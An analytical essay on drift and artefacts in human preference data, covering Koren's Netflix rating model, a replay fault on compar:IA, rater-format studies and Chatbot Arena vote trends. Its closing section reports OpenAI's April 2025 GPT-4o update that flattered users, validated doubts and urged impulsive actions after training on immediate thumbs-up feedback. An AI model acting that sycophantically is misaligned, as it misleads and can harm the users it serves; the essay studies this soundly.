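Most customers in the data gave their first rating in 2004 or later, and Koren considered whether the jump occurred because these newcomers were easier to please than the early adopters. Netflix might also have become better at showing people films they would like, by improving its recommendations or its page. Or people might have begun to rate everything more generously, perhaps because Netflix had changed the words attached to the stars. When Koren was writing, Netflix labelled five stars "loved it".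 If the label had once been something like "superb movie", fewer films would have earned five stars. Koren only conjectured that the wording had changed, and cites no record of it.

To test whether newcomers caused the jump, Koren looked only at customers who had rated films before 2003 and found a strong rise among them too. Newcomers therefore cannot be the whole cause, but they may have contributed, since Koren doesn't report how large the rise was among the earlier customers.

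To compare the other two explanations, Koren had to separate how generously people rated in general from how well the films suited them.

### The model, term by term

The simplest version ignores time:

b_ui = µ + b_u + b_i

Here b_ui is the predicted rating of film i by user u, and µ is the mean of all ratings. The user's bias, b_u, is how far that user tends to rate above or below the mean, and the film's bias, b_i, is how far its ratings tend to be above or below the mean. In Koren's example, the mean is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 stars higher than the average film, and Joe, a critical user, rates films 0.3 stars lower than the average user does. Joe's predicted rating for *Titanic* is therefore 3.7 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 3.9 stars.

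Koren then let the biases change with the day, t:

b_ui(t) = µ + b_u + α_u · dev_u(t) + b_u,t + (b_i + b_i,Bin(t)) · c_u(t)

- **Film periods.** Bin(t) is the period that contains day t, one of 30 lasting about ten weeks each. The term b_i,Bin(t) raises or lowers film i's rating for that period, because a film's popularity changes slowly, for instance when one of its actors appears in something new.
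- **Slow drift.** The number α_u sets how fast and in which direction user u drifts. The function dev_u(t) is the number of days between t and the user's mean rating date, raised to the power 0.4, with a minus sign for days before that date. The power makes the drift level off: 100 days gives 6.3 and 400 days gives only 11.
- **Single days.** The term b_u,t is a separate adjustment for each user on each day, about 40 per user on average. Koren added it because the ratings a user gave on one day tended to cluster around one value. The user's mood could explain this, as could the influence of one rating on the next, or another member of the household using the account.
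- **Spread.** The factor c_u(t), which also has a stable part and a daily part, captures how widely the user spreads the ratings. At 1.4, *Titanic*'s advantage of 0.5 becomes 0.7.

A fitting program chooses all these numbers together to make the squared prediction errors small, with a penalty that keeps each adjustment near zero unless the ratings support it. Koren tested the predictions on over 1.4 million other ratings, each given later than the same user's training ratings. He measured accuracy by the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, in stars.

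| Terms in the model | RMSE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Constant user and film biases | 0.9799 | – |
| Film periods added | 0.9771 | 0.0028 |
| Slow drift added | 0.9731 | 0.0040 |
| Single-day term added | 0.9605 | 0.0126 |
| Spread factor added | 0.9555 | 0.0050 |

The single-day term accounts for about half of the total reduction. Koren also tried a more flexible curve for the slow drift. It helped on its own (0.9714) but made almost no difference once the model had the single-day term (0.9603), probably because the curve had been picking up short-lived changes. These reductions are small in absolute terms, but Netflix's own recommendation system scored 0.9514, and Koren's model nearly matched it without using any information about which films suit which people.

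### One harsh day

Suppose Joe comes home in a bad mood and rates four films.

| Film | Film's bias | Predicted for Joe on an ordinary day | Joe's rating that day | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic* | +0.5 | 3.9 | 3 | −0.9 |
| Film B | −0.4 | 3.0 | 2 | −1.0 |
| Film C | +0.8 | 4.2 | 3 | −1.2 |
| Film D | −0.5 | 2.9 | 2 | −0.9 |

The differences average −1.0, so the single-day term for Joe on that date is about −1.0. Subtracting that term leaves +0.1, 0, −0.2 and +0.1, the part that might reflect Joe's taste.

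Without the single-day term, Joe's bad mood would affect the estimate of his permanent bias. If he had also rated 16 films on ordinary days, at 0.3 below the average user, his bias over all 20 ratings would be −0.5. The model would then predict 3.7 stars for *Titanic* on every future day, instead of the correct 3.9. A term that applies only to one past day can therefore improve predictions of later ratings.

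### What the model revealed about 2004

Koren's full model adds an interaction term to a baseline prediction. This term measures how well a film suits a particular user, beyond the film's overall popularity and how generously the user tends to rate. Koren averaged the baseline and the interaction term separately by date.

The interaction part rose steadily from early 2004, which fits with Netflix getting better at matching people with films. The baseline made a single jump at about the same time. That jump was smaller than the change in the interaction part but still clear, so something besides better matching seems to have raised the ratings. Koren concludes that identifying this other cause may require extra information about the circumstances.

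People plausibly changed how they used the stars, but the baseline also includes the film biases, so it would jump if a new page had steered everyone towards widely liked films, even if nobody had become more generous. Ratings of the same films by the same people before and after the change would help settle this, but the data has none because it keeps only the latest rating when someone rated a film twice. The jump was also a single step with no reported return to the earlier level, so it doesn't count as an episode.

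The jump also distorted the finding that older films got higher ratings. Part of the rise with age was in the baseline, which made older films look better in themselves. But the baseline rose only between film ages of about 1,000 and 1,500 days, and all ratings of films older than 1,500 days must have been given after the jump. When Koren kept only the roughly 44 million ratings of films at least that old, the baseline no longer rose with age. In preference data, an unnoticed change to the rating page could similarly look like an improvement in the models introduced after it.

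### Why Koren kept the old ratings

Koren found that giving older ratings less weight, an obvious response to such a change, made predictions worse. He tried many rates of exponential decay, in which a rating counts for less the older it is. Predictions improved as the decay became weaker and were best with no decay, even though users' tastes and rating habits did change over the years.

Part of the reason is that ratings are scarce. A later version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* reports that the average user had rated 208 films, which is about 1% of those available. Old ratings also carry information about the films. If someone gave two thrillers the same high rating in one week of 2001, that is evidence that the two films appeal to the same people, even if the person who rated them has since lost interest in thrillers.

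In a second model, Koren let the influence of one rating on another fade with the time between them, at a different rate for each user. Errors on old ratings still counted as much as errors on new ones. Accounting for time this way lowered the model's RMSE from 0.9002 to 0.8885. Communications of the ACM (2009) reported that other contestants had noticed that ratings changed over time but had trouble using this.

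The argument depends on being able to model the temporary effects. Netflix's data identified the user and day of every rating, and the averages imply about five ratings per user per active day for estimating a single-day term. Many preference datasets have no reliable rater identifiers. Unlike films, a chatbot's answers also change with each version, so old preference labels can lose value even when the raters' judgement hasn't changed. Deciding whether to discount old labels needs a separate test.

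### What cancels in a comparison

The single-day term improved Koren's predictions the most, but it has no counterpart in preference labels, because a mood that lowers both rewards equally doesn't change the gap between them. On the harsh day, Joe still rated *Titanic* above Film B, by 3 stars to 2, as the model would predict for an ordinary day. A jump like the one in 2004 could therefore leave preference labels unchanged if it raised all ratings equally.

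This works only if the rater makes the two judgements together. If Joe had given Film B its usual 3 stars on an ordinary day and then *Titanic* 3 stars on the harsh one, comparing the stars would give a tie. The ends of a scale cause a similar problem, because a rater in a harsh enough mood gives both items one star.

A change in spread doesn't cancel either. If a tired rater sees only half the usual difference between two answers, a gap of 1.39 in log-odds shrinks to 0.69, and an 80% preference falls to 67%. But if the rater has only stopped giving one or five stars, the preference label shouldn't change.

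The change of wording that Koren suspected might also have affected comparisons between films. A viewer can love a silly comedy more than a grim war film they consider better. Replacing labels about quality with labels about enjoyment would raise some films' ratings more than others', and could reverse the order of a pair.

### An accidental experiment on a French comparison site

The clearest evidence that a page can change preference labels comes from compar:IA, a French government site where visitors put a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines a cost-saving feature introduced on the site in March 2026. If a model had recently answered the same opening prompt, the site randomly either generated a fresh answer, which appeared on the screen as the model wrote it, or replayed a stored one. The developers meant replays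 to look like live writing, but a fault shortened the pauses. The median replay took 0.3 seconds to appear, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh answer.

Visitors strongly preferred the fresh answers. Replays won only 22% of the 474 votes that paired a replay with a fresh answer and did not end in a tie. Comparing answers to the same prompt across 1,005 non-tied votes, Chen and colleagues estimate that being a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (standard error 4.4).

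Differences in the text don't explain this. For 265 stored texts that received decisive votes both fresh and replayed, the same texts won 57% of the time when fresh and 29% when replayed. That is a shift of about 1.1 on the reward scale, enough to turn a 75% preference into an even split. Voters were also more likely to call the replayed answers superficial or incorrect, so anyone who read their reasons would have blamed the model.

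When both answers were replays, the left one won 49% of decisive votes. This is weak evidence of cancellation, because the site places the answers at random and the figure should be near 50% regardless of how the page looks. The thumbs-up button is more informative because it applies to one answer at a time. Answers got a thumbs-up 5.6% of the time when both were fresh, and 1.4 points less often when both were replays. This drop in absolute verdicts affected both answers, so a vote between them could not reveal it. Chen and colleagues do not report whether the better of two replays still won as often as it would have if both had been fresh.

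The time an answer took to write mattered much less. When congestion slowed an answer that was appearing gradually, doubling its time changed its chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 points. Slow answers made visitors less likely to ask a second question, but a delay that affects both answers doesn't favor either one in the vote.

A reward model trained on these votes would have no information about how the page had displayed each answer. If replays fell equally often on better and worse answers, they would act like noise, reducing an 80% preference to about 75%, as a flip rate of roughly 9% would. If one model's answers came from the store more often than another's, replays would create a bias against that model and its style.

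The size of the penalty may be different for paid raters. The ten most common prompts accounted for 62% of the answers that could have been replays. Many of the prompts were short questions, such as what the capital of France is, and many of the site's visitors are students. Paid raters who must read both answers in full might care less about how the text arrives.

### Order, format, wording and buttons

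In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) recruited 106 people through Prolific and randomly assigned them to read chatbot answers or listen to them. They kept data from 94 of them, who rated pairs of answers to 100 prompts from PRISM. Based on average ratings, readers and listeners favoured the same answer for 53 prompts, about as many as expected by chance.

Some of that disagreement must be ordinary noise, since each answer had only about nine raters in each format. But a statistical test showed that the format moved preferences in different directions on different prompts. Length is one likely reason. Longer answers got higher ratings in both formats, but the advantage was smaller when people listened. This change doesn't cancel out when two answers are compared, because they usually differ in length.

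The answer shown second also scored about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, in both formats. When the order is random, this only adds noise. If a page update broke the randomisation and always put the new model's answer second, the effect would bias the scores towards the new model.

There is less evidence on wording. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of paths that a vehicle could take across a grid while collecting points. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking another group which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved their choices slightly towards the path with more points. Asking a third which path "reflects better decision-making" had no clear effect. Each group had only nine people, and comparing paths on a grid is very different from comparing chatbot answers. Training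 people to apply a particular standard had a clearer effect on their choices in the same task, so a new set of instructions could probably shift preference labels too.

The choice of buttons matters because many raters have no preference. Suppose 40% of raters prefer answer A, 24% prefer B and 36% see no difference, which is about the share of ties among voters on compar:IA. If the page has a tie button and the developer drops the ties, A wins 62.5% of the remaining labels. If the page has no tie button and the undecided raters split evenly, A wins 58%. If two-thirds of them choose B because it is longer, A wins 52%. Removing the tie button could therefore lower A's share from 62.5% to 58% or 52% without changing anyone's opinion, which is one reason to record page changes on sites such as Chatbot Arena.

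Raters may not notice errors in a labelling page. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between two chatbot answers and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one, and participants missed the swap in 91% of these trials. The swap was harder to spot because they could no longer see the two answers side by side. But many labelling pages save a choice without showing it again, so raters have even less chance to catch an error. After each update, a developer should submit test choices and check which answers the database has recorded as preferred.

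## Chatbot Arena, 2023–24: events, page changes and newcomers

The largest public record of preference votes comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where anyone can compare two language models for free. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It had collected over 240,000 votes when *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described its methods, and about 1.8 million by August 2024.

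*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses the public log of these votes to test whether people judge the same models differently over time. It also examines page changes and the arrival of new models and new voters, which makes it the closest existing test of all three triggers on preference data. However, most of its tests concern the absolute verdict "both are bad" rather than the choice between A and B.

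### Models that stayed the same

The log records the date of each vote, the two models, the verdict, the prompt's language, the lengths of the prompt and answers, and tags for the prompt's difficulty. It contains no prompt or answer text. A scrambled identifier, derived from the voter's network address, links votes from the same source.

Chen and colleagues wanted pairs of models that had not changed, so that any change in the votes had to come from the voters, the prompts or the site. They included 33 dated versions that vendors publish as fixed, such as gpt-4-0314, and 73 models with a single published set of weights. They excluded 23 names that could point to different models over time. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs between May 2023 and August 2024.

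A fixed version of a model can still behave differently if the company running it changes the hidden instructions or the limit on answer length. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of such changes in the length of answers from 40 models, and found that it was stable for only eight. Answers from Llama 3 70B, for instance, grew longer by 5.9% a month although its weights stayed the same.

### A threshold for acceptable answers

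Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a simple model. The voter perceives the two answers as having qualities q(A) and q(B), and has a threshold r that an answer must reach to be acceptable:

"Both are bad" if max(q(A), q(B)) < r; otherwise the voter picks the answer with the higher q

Suppose a voter rates answer A at 6 out of 10 and answer B at 4. If the voter's threshold for an acceptable answer is 5, the vote goes to A. If the threshold rises to 7, the vote becomes "both are bad", although the voter still considers A better by the same margin. The vote also becomes "both are bad" if the threshold stays at 5 but the voter reads more closely and takes two points off each answer for newly noticed flaws. Readers of the data can't tell from the vote which change occurred, and Chen and colleagues call the voter pickier in either case.

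The model leaves out ties. It also doesn't guarantee that the stronger model will keep the same share of the remaining votes when the threshold rises. For example, the stronger model might win 60% of comparisons between poor answers and 70% of comparisons between good ones. If a higher threshold mostly removes comparisons between poor answers, the stronger model's share rises even though preferences haven't changed, which could hide an increase in noise.

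### The comparison within pairs

A simple average over all votes would be misleading because the models on the site improved so much. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting ties as half a win. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% in the first month to 20.6% in the last, apparently because voters became harsher as the models improved.

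To separate the two, Chen and colleagues gave each pair of models its own baseline:

P("both are bad") = baseline of the pair + β × months since May 2023

Each pair's baseline accounts for how good its two models are. A pair of small open models might start at 30% and a pair of GPT-4 versions at 10%. β measures only how much the percentage rises within each pair. The table shows β for each kind of verdict, in percentage points per month, with standard errors in brackets.

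| Outcome | Average share | Monthly change, whole period | Monthly change, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | 17.1% | +1.71 (0.18) | +1.91 (0.23) |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 (0.14) | −1.96 (0.16) |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 (0.22) | +0.05 (0.29) |
| Stronger model wins, among decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 (0.13) | 0.00 (0.13) |

The rise in "both are bad" votes is also visible without a regression. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

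The total rise over 15 months is less certain than the monthly rate. Most of the votes (92%) are from 2024, and the typical vote came from a pair that was on the site for only about two months, so the long-run curve joins many short, overlapping stretches. Among the few pairs judged over at least six months, the rise was slower, at 1.10 points a month.

This is drift rather than an episode, because the change built up gradually and had not reversed when the log ended. Chen and colleagues explain it with adaptation-level theory, the psychological theory that people judge things against a standard set by their recent experience. As chatbots improve, an answer that once seemed good looks mediocre. The explanation is plausible, but the models' average quality rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew over the same months would fit equally well.

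### Steady preferences and what they rule out

The stronger model's share of decisive votes matters most for preference labels, because extra flips would pull it towards 50%. The share showed no trend over the 7.4 months of data from 2024, with a 95% interval for the change running from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 1.9. If an extra 6% of choices had flipped by August, the share would have fallen from 66.5% to about 64.5%, just outside that interval. Voters therefore did not become much noisier over this period, unless the loss of poor answers from the decisive votes hid the change.

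The 2023 data are less reassuring. In the first few months, the stronger model's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its May level, then settled about 4 to 6 points below it from December. Chen and colleagues point out that there were few votes then, on a small set of early models, but noisier voting would also produce such a drop.

*ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* (2026), an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, says the study found that users had stopped distinguishing better answers from worse ones, but the 2024 figures suggest the opposite. The article includes no comment from outside researchers, and no critique or reanalysis of the study seems to have been published yet.

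Drift in absolute verdicts can still affect a ranking. Some ratings, including those that Chen and colleagues calculate, count a tie or a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. Suppose one model always wins two-thirds of the decisive votes. If 70% of votes are decisive, it scores 61.7% overall, which implies a gap of 0.48 on the reward scale. If only 56% are decisive, it scores 59.3%, and the gap shrinks to 0.38. The models appear closer even though voters' preferences between them haven't changed. A developer who trains only on the decisive votes avoids this problem but gets fewer labels from the same number of voters.

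### Harder prompts

Voters on Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, so their verdicts could have become harsher because the prompts became harder. Adjusting for language, code, mathematics and seven difficulty tags reduced the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.63 points. The rise was smaller for easy English prompts in single-turn conversations (1.30 points) and for pairs in which both models had a stable answer length (1.16 points).

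One language model had tagged every prompt in the log by the same criteria, so the tags mean the same thing in both years. By contrast, the site's operator switched tagging models in 2025, and the share of prompts tagged as "instruction following" fell largely because of the switch, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*.

The adjustments can't rule out that prompts became harder in ways the tags miss, because all the recorded features of the prompts and conversations together explain only about 2% of the variation in verdicts within a pair. The best check would use identical prompts. Chen and colleagues come closest with prompts marked in the log as recurring very often. The rise for these was 1.61 points a month, but there were so few votes that the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 3.5. The mix of prompts within that group could also have changed.

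### Page changes and 36 placebo dates

Arena's software is public, so Chen and colleagues could date changes to the voting page from its source code. They found 56 changes, eleven of which affected at least 50 lines. They took the votes from the 21 days before and after each of these eleven, fitted a separate trend to each side, and measured the jump in "both are bad" at the date of the change, again within pairs.

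Ignoring direction, the jumps averaged 1.6 points. Chen and colleagues repeated the calculation for 36 placebo dates, all at least ten days away from a major change, and found the same average. The jump was statistically significant for two of the eleven page changes (18%) and for 14% of the placebo dates. Both of the significant page changes coincided with fewer "both are bad" votes.

A test at the 5% level should have flagged about two of the 36 placebo dates, but it flagged about five. Frese's placebo tests on opinion surveys also produced too many false positives. Without the placebo dates, an analyst might have concluded that the April and May 2024 page changes made voters more lenient.

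The result is weaker evidence about interface changes in general. The number of altered lines is a poor measure of what voters noticed, and one of the eleven changes was described as "Improve docs and format code". The dates show when programmers changed the code, which may not be when the new page went live. The estimates for the six changes in 2023 are also imprecise, with standard errors between 0.9 and 2.6 points, so the test could have missed an effect of two or three points.

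A later redesign did affect how people voted between models. On 27 May 2025 the site launched a new page that let people continue a conversation after voting. The winning answer was added to the conversation, two newly drawn models replied to the next message, and the visitor could vote again. About 30% of the votes in LMArena's data were second or later votes in a conversation. Including them lowered the scores of every Gemini model and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

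This shift could have happened without any change in raters' taste. The Gemini models did better in later rounds when the previous winning answer also came from a Gemini model, so part of the shift probably comes from models having to continue another model's conversation. The shift is not temporary, because the new page changed what people were judging.

### New top-rated models

The release of a much better model is the closest the study has to a salient event. Chen and colleagues used the same method to estimate the jump in "both are bad" votes on each of five dates when a new model topped the ratings. The first was GPT-4 Turbo's arrival in November 2023, with an estimated jump of 1.26 points and a standard error of 1.56. The table lists the other four in date order with the major page changes of 2024.

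| Date in 2024 | What happened | Jump in "both are bad", points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Page change | −0.30 | 0.72 |
| 9 February | Page change | +1.54 | 0.80 |
| 10 April | New version of GPT-4 Turbo | −1.29 | 0.63 |
| 15 April | Page change | −1.74 | 0.35 |
| 10 May | Page change | −2.26 | 0.98 |
| 14 May | GPT-4o | +4.95 | 0.91 |
| 30 June | Page change | −0.43 | 0.56 |
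| 18 July | Experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro | +1.09 | 1.21 |
| 7 August | New version of ChatGPT's GPT-4o | +8.70 | 0.46 |

The jumps go in both directions, so a better model does not consistently make voters harsher towards older ones. GPT-4o's arrival is the best candidate for such an effect. Pairs that included GPT-4o cannot have caused that jump, because they had no earlier votes for comparison.

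I would call the 4.95-point jump suggestive. If jumps on the placebo dates follow a bell curve with an average size of 1.6 points, one this large would occur on roughly one ordinary date in 75. The chance of seeing at least one across the five arrivals is then about 7%. The true chance may be lower, because the placebo dates include the quiet months of 2023, when estimates were noisier.

It is also hard to isolate because the page had gained a new text box four days earlier, and the 21-day windows around the two dates contain mostly the same votes. The April model and page change present the same problem, since they are only five days apart.

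The jump on 7 August is far too large to be ordinary variation, but its cause is unclear. Traffic rose at the same time, from about 5,808 votes a day to 7,511. If newcomers cast all the additional votes, they made up about 23% of the total. To raise the overall share of "both are bad" votes by 8.70 points on their own, they would have had to choose that option about 38 points more often than everyone else. More likely, existing voters also voted differently, different people replaced some of them, or the prompts or answers were different that week.

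The log ends on 14 August, one week later, which is too soon to tell whether the jump was temporary or lasting. Leaving out the week of the jump lowers the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.56 points, so the main result doesn't depend on that week.

### Newcomers and experienced voters

Chen and colleagues compared cohorts of new voters by looking at each identifier's first recorded vote. For the same pair of models, a first vote was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later that the voter arrived. By August 2024, the difference from May 2023 had reached 11.6 points (standard error 2.7). The later arrivals had no earlier recorded votes on Arena, so they probably either had higher standards from using chatbots elsewhere or were a different kind of person from the early enthusiasts.

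Existing voters also became harsher. The estimated change within the same identifier was 1.90 points a month, based on the 24,508 identifiers seen over at least a month. It was 2.30 points when the same identifier was used to judge the same pair more than a month apart, though only 11,642 votes allow that comparison. If each identifier is one person, a change in who votes cannot explain these figures.

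Within the same calendar month, votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" than votes from less experienced voters. So if news coverage brings in many newcomers, the share of "both are bad" votes should fall slightly, even though these newcomers are harsher than those of a year earlier. Experience may not cause the difference, because people who stay for ten votes may have been more critical from the start.

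The identifiers also make the comparison less exact because they follow network addresses. Two people in one office can share an identifier, and someone who votes first at home and then on a phone can appear twice. Some "first votes" in 2024 therefore came from people who had voted before. That would make later cohorts look harsher than real newcomers were, but the gap between experienced and less experienced voters was 2.56 points, which seems too small to explain most of the 11.6-point rise.

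These are differences in leniency, which doesn't measure how reliably newcomers choose between A and B. Chen and colleagues don't report how often first votes favored the stronger model, but this could be calculated from the public log. The log should contain roughly 175,000 decisive first votes on pairs of clearly unequal strength, enough to detect a difference of even two or three percentage points in the flip rate between first votes and later ones.

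### The previous battle

Seeing one excellent answer might make the next two look worse. The site chooses which models a voter sees, so Chen and colleagues could test this almost as an experiment by checking whether a vote depended on the strength of the better model in the voter's previous comparison.

Model strength in a voter's previous comparison had no clear effect on the next vote in the main test. For each additional 100 rating points in the previous comparison, the chance of a "both are bad" vote fell by 0.11 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. A model rated 400 points above another has ten-to-one odds of beating it. When Chen and colleagues compared each voter only with themselves, the drop was 0.25 percentage points, so a strong model was followed by slightly milder verdicts. The test includes only people who came back for another vote, so it misses anyone who left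 in disappointment.

This makes it unlikely that the GPT-4o jump came from voters becoming harsher simply because they had just seen a very good answer on the site. They may have used GPT-4o elsewhere or read about it, or the jump may have had another cause.

### Shocks that all voters share

Some of the best evidence that whole weeks can be unusual comes from the standard error of the monthly rise, a measure of how much the estimate would vary by chance. Its size depends on which votes are assumed to be independent. When Chen and colleagues allowed votes on the same pair of models to be related, the standard error was 0.07 points. When they also allowed votes in the same calendar week to be related, it rose to 0.18.

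Voters in the same week share conditions, such as a news story that makes everybody a little harsher for seven days. An average 2024 week has about 35,000 votes on these pairs. They would measure that week's mood very precisely, but they are only one observation of how moods vary from week to week, and the whole period has 68 such observations. Treating votes in the same week as independent ignores these shared swings and so overstates how precisely the votes measure the trend.

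Here the variance is about 6.6 times as large with weekly clustering as without it, so most of the uncertainty about the trend comes from movements that many pairs shared in the same week. These shared movements could be the kind of episode that matters for preference data, but the calculation doesn't identify their source. News, a temporary fault on the site, a school holiday that changes who votes, or a popular type of prompt would each produce them.

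Comparative verdicts seem to have much smaller shared swings. For the stronger model's share, Chen and colleagues report only the standard error with weekly clustering, 0.13. The one without clustering can be roughly estimated from that of the "both are bad" share, which is 0.07. The stronger model's share comes from about half as many votes, and a 67–33 split varies more by chance than a 17–83 split. Together these should make its standard error about 1.75 times as large, or 0.12. If the pairs are otherwise similar, shared weekly shocks added very little.

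That is encouraging for anyone who trains on choices between two answers, though it applies mainly to noise. If everyone flipped their choices more often for a week, the stronger model's share would fall on most pairs. A week-long preference for longer answers might not lower it, because either model may have written the longer one.

### Removing the drift with frozen references

If the verdicts on all unchanged models drift together, the drift in some can be used to correct the others. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. Anyone tracking only one of those 17 would have thought the model was getting worse.

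For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated how much harsher votes were each month from pairs that did not include that model, and subtracted this amount from the model's own results. If "both are bad" rises from 15% to 18% on one model's pairs between March and April, and by 2 points on all the other pairs, the corrected April figure is 16%. Only the remaining 1-point rise needs an explanation specific to that model.

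The correction reduced the average trend from +1.40 to +0.19 points a month, or by about 86%. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall. Each model's correction came from other models' pairs, so the reduction could not result just from fitting that model's own votes.

The correction removes anything the pairs share, including pickier voters, harder prompts and changes to the site. Chen and colleagues suggest a stricter version that would also hold the task constant by using fixed prompts and answers. They caution against removing all drift, because if people now need more from a chatbot, a measure of current satisfaction should reflect that. They therefore recommend reporting both the raw and corrected figures.

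LMArena sets the score of one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 on its leaderboard and expresses every other score relative to it. This keeps the scale comparable between dates, but it can't be used to detect whether voters have become harsher, because a shift shared by all models cancels out.

The fixed-pair analysis stops in August 2024, and later figures suggest that dissatisfaction fell. In AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), Peter Gostev of Arena reports the share of "both are bad" votes in comparisons among the 25 best models. It was roughly 17 to 20% before OpenAI released o1, the first model that reasons at length, about 12% afterwards, and about 9% most recently. The models in this group keep changing, so the decline doesn't show that voters became more lenient. Models may have improved faster than expectations rose. Gostev also believes that users' expectations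 have shifted, but measuring that shift would require fixed pairs from the later period.

### Preferences in the weeks after an event

All the jumps at page changes and model arrivals are in "both are bad" votes. Chen and colleagues do not report the same estimates for the stronger model's share, so their study doesn't show whether choices between A and B become noisier in the week after an event. The flat trend for 2024 doesn't show this either, because a single noisy week in the middle of the year could leave the slope unchanged.

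Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) also studied this log in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, and their results give an indirect hint about timing. They found that votes between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as lopsided, in log-odds, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the versions' scores. For example, a predicted 70% win rate becomes 76%. They worried that timing might explain this, because Arena shows new models especially often after launch and frequently pairs them with their predecessors.

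It apparently didn't. The figure was 1.36 when Bakshi and colleagues gave every model a separate score for each week, and 1.64 when they dropped each model's first four weeks. A pair's decisiveness barely varied with the share of its votes that came from launch periods, changing by a factor of 0.99 for each standard deviation. If launches made voters noisier, pairs with a larger share should have looked less decisive. Flipping an additional 10% of choices would cut a typical pair's log-odds by about a fifth. But most of these launches were routine and attracted little news coverage, and the calculation pools all of a pair's votes, so it could miss a week of noisier votes after one famous launch.

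Their results also imply that anyone monitoring votes around a launch could see more undecided votes even if the voters haven't changed. Comparisons between two versions of the same model end in a tie or "both are bad" 44% of the time, compared with 35% for unrelated models. If a launch raises the share of same-model comparisons from 5% to 25% of all votes, the overall rate of undecided votes rises by almost 2 points. Comparing rates within each pair of models would separate this effect from a real change in voting.

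The direct test would be easy to run on the public log. An average week in 2024 has about 17,800 decisive votes on pairs with a clearly stronger model, so the stronger model's share of those votes would have a sampling error of about 0.35 percentage points. If an event flipped an additional 10% of choices, that share would fall from 66.5% to 63.2%. An analyst could look for such a fall in the weeks after GPT-4o's arrival and the August surge, within the same model pairs and among voters who were already active, and compare it with falls at placebo dates.

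The same log could be used to test for some kinds of bias, because it records the length of both answers and flags refusals. For example, longer answers might win more often after an event, within the same pairs of models, and a check on the stronger model's win rate could miss that shift. Bias on a particular subject is harder to find because the log lacks the prompts. A smaller Arena release of about 106,000 votes from June to August 2024 includes the text and may show what people were asking when their verdicts changed that August.

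## Feedback given at the moment of use: ChatGPT in April 2025

Voters on Chatbot Arena and people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT usually judge answers right after reading them, before acting on any advice. If an answer is pleasant to read but turns out to be wrong, an immediate rating reflects only how pleasant it was. This can happen at any time, not just during a temporary period of rater noise, and it probably contributed to a ChatGPT update that OpenAI had to withdraw within days.

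### The update and the rollback

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users between Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

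OpenAI's shorter statement from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback". The longer statement explains that OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once, and that the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the clicks probably amplified the shift toward it.

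The failure therefore can't be attributed simply to the clicks. Neither statement reports retraining the model with one change left out, which would show how much each change contributed. The shorter statement also says OpenAI already used clicks in training, so the new element may have been the separate signal or its weight.

A new signal can weaken an old one even if people click the same way as before. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the clicks score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the clicks have 10% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.7 points (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2). At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. A check for unusual weeks in the click data would miss this change because the clicks are the same in both cases.

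OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions on randomly chosen users, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and it released the new version because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

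OpenAI says its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The first two are immediate reactions, much like the new training signal. If such reactions favour flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will pass a test based on them.

### Why more clicks don't help

As labels accumulate, noise averages out and a reward model can more easily learn a consistent preference for agreeable answers. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 2% of candid answers and 3% of flattering ones. With 1,000 answers of each kind, the counts are about 20 and 30, a difference that could be due to chance. With a million of each, the counts are about 20,000 and 30,000, and a model trained on them will almost certainly learn to favour flattery.

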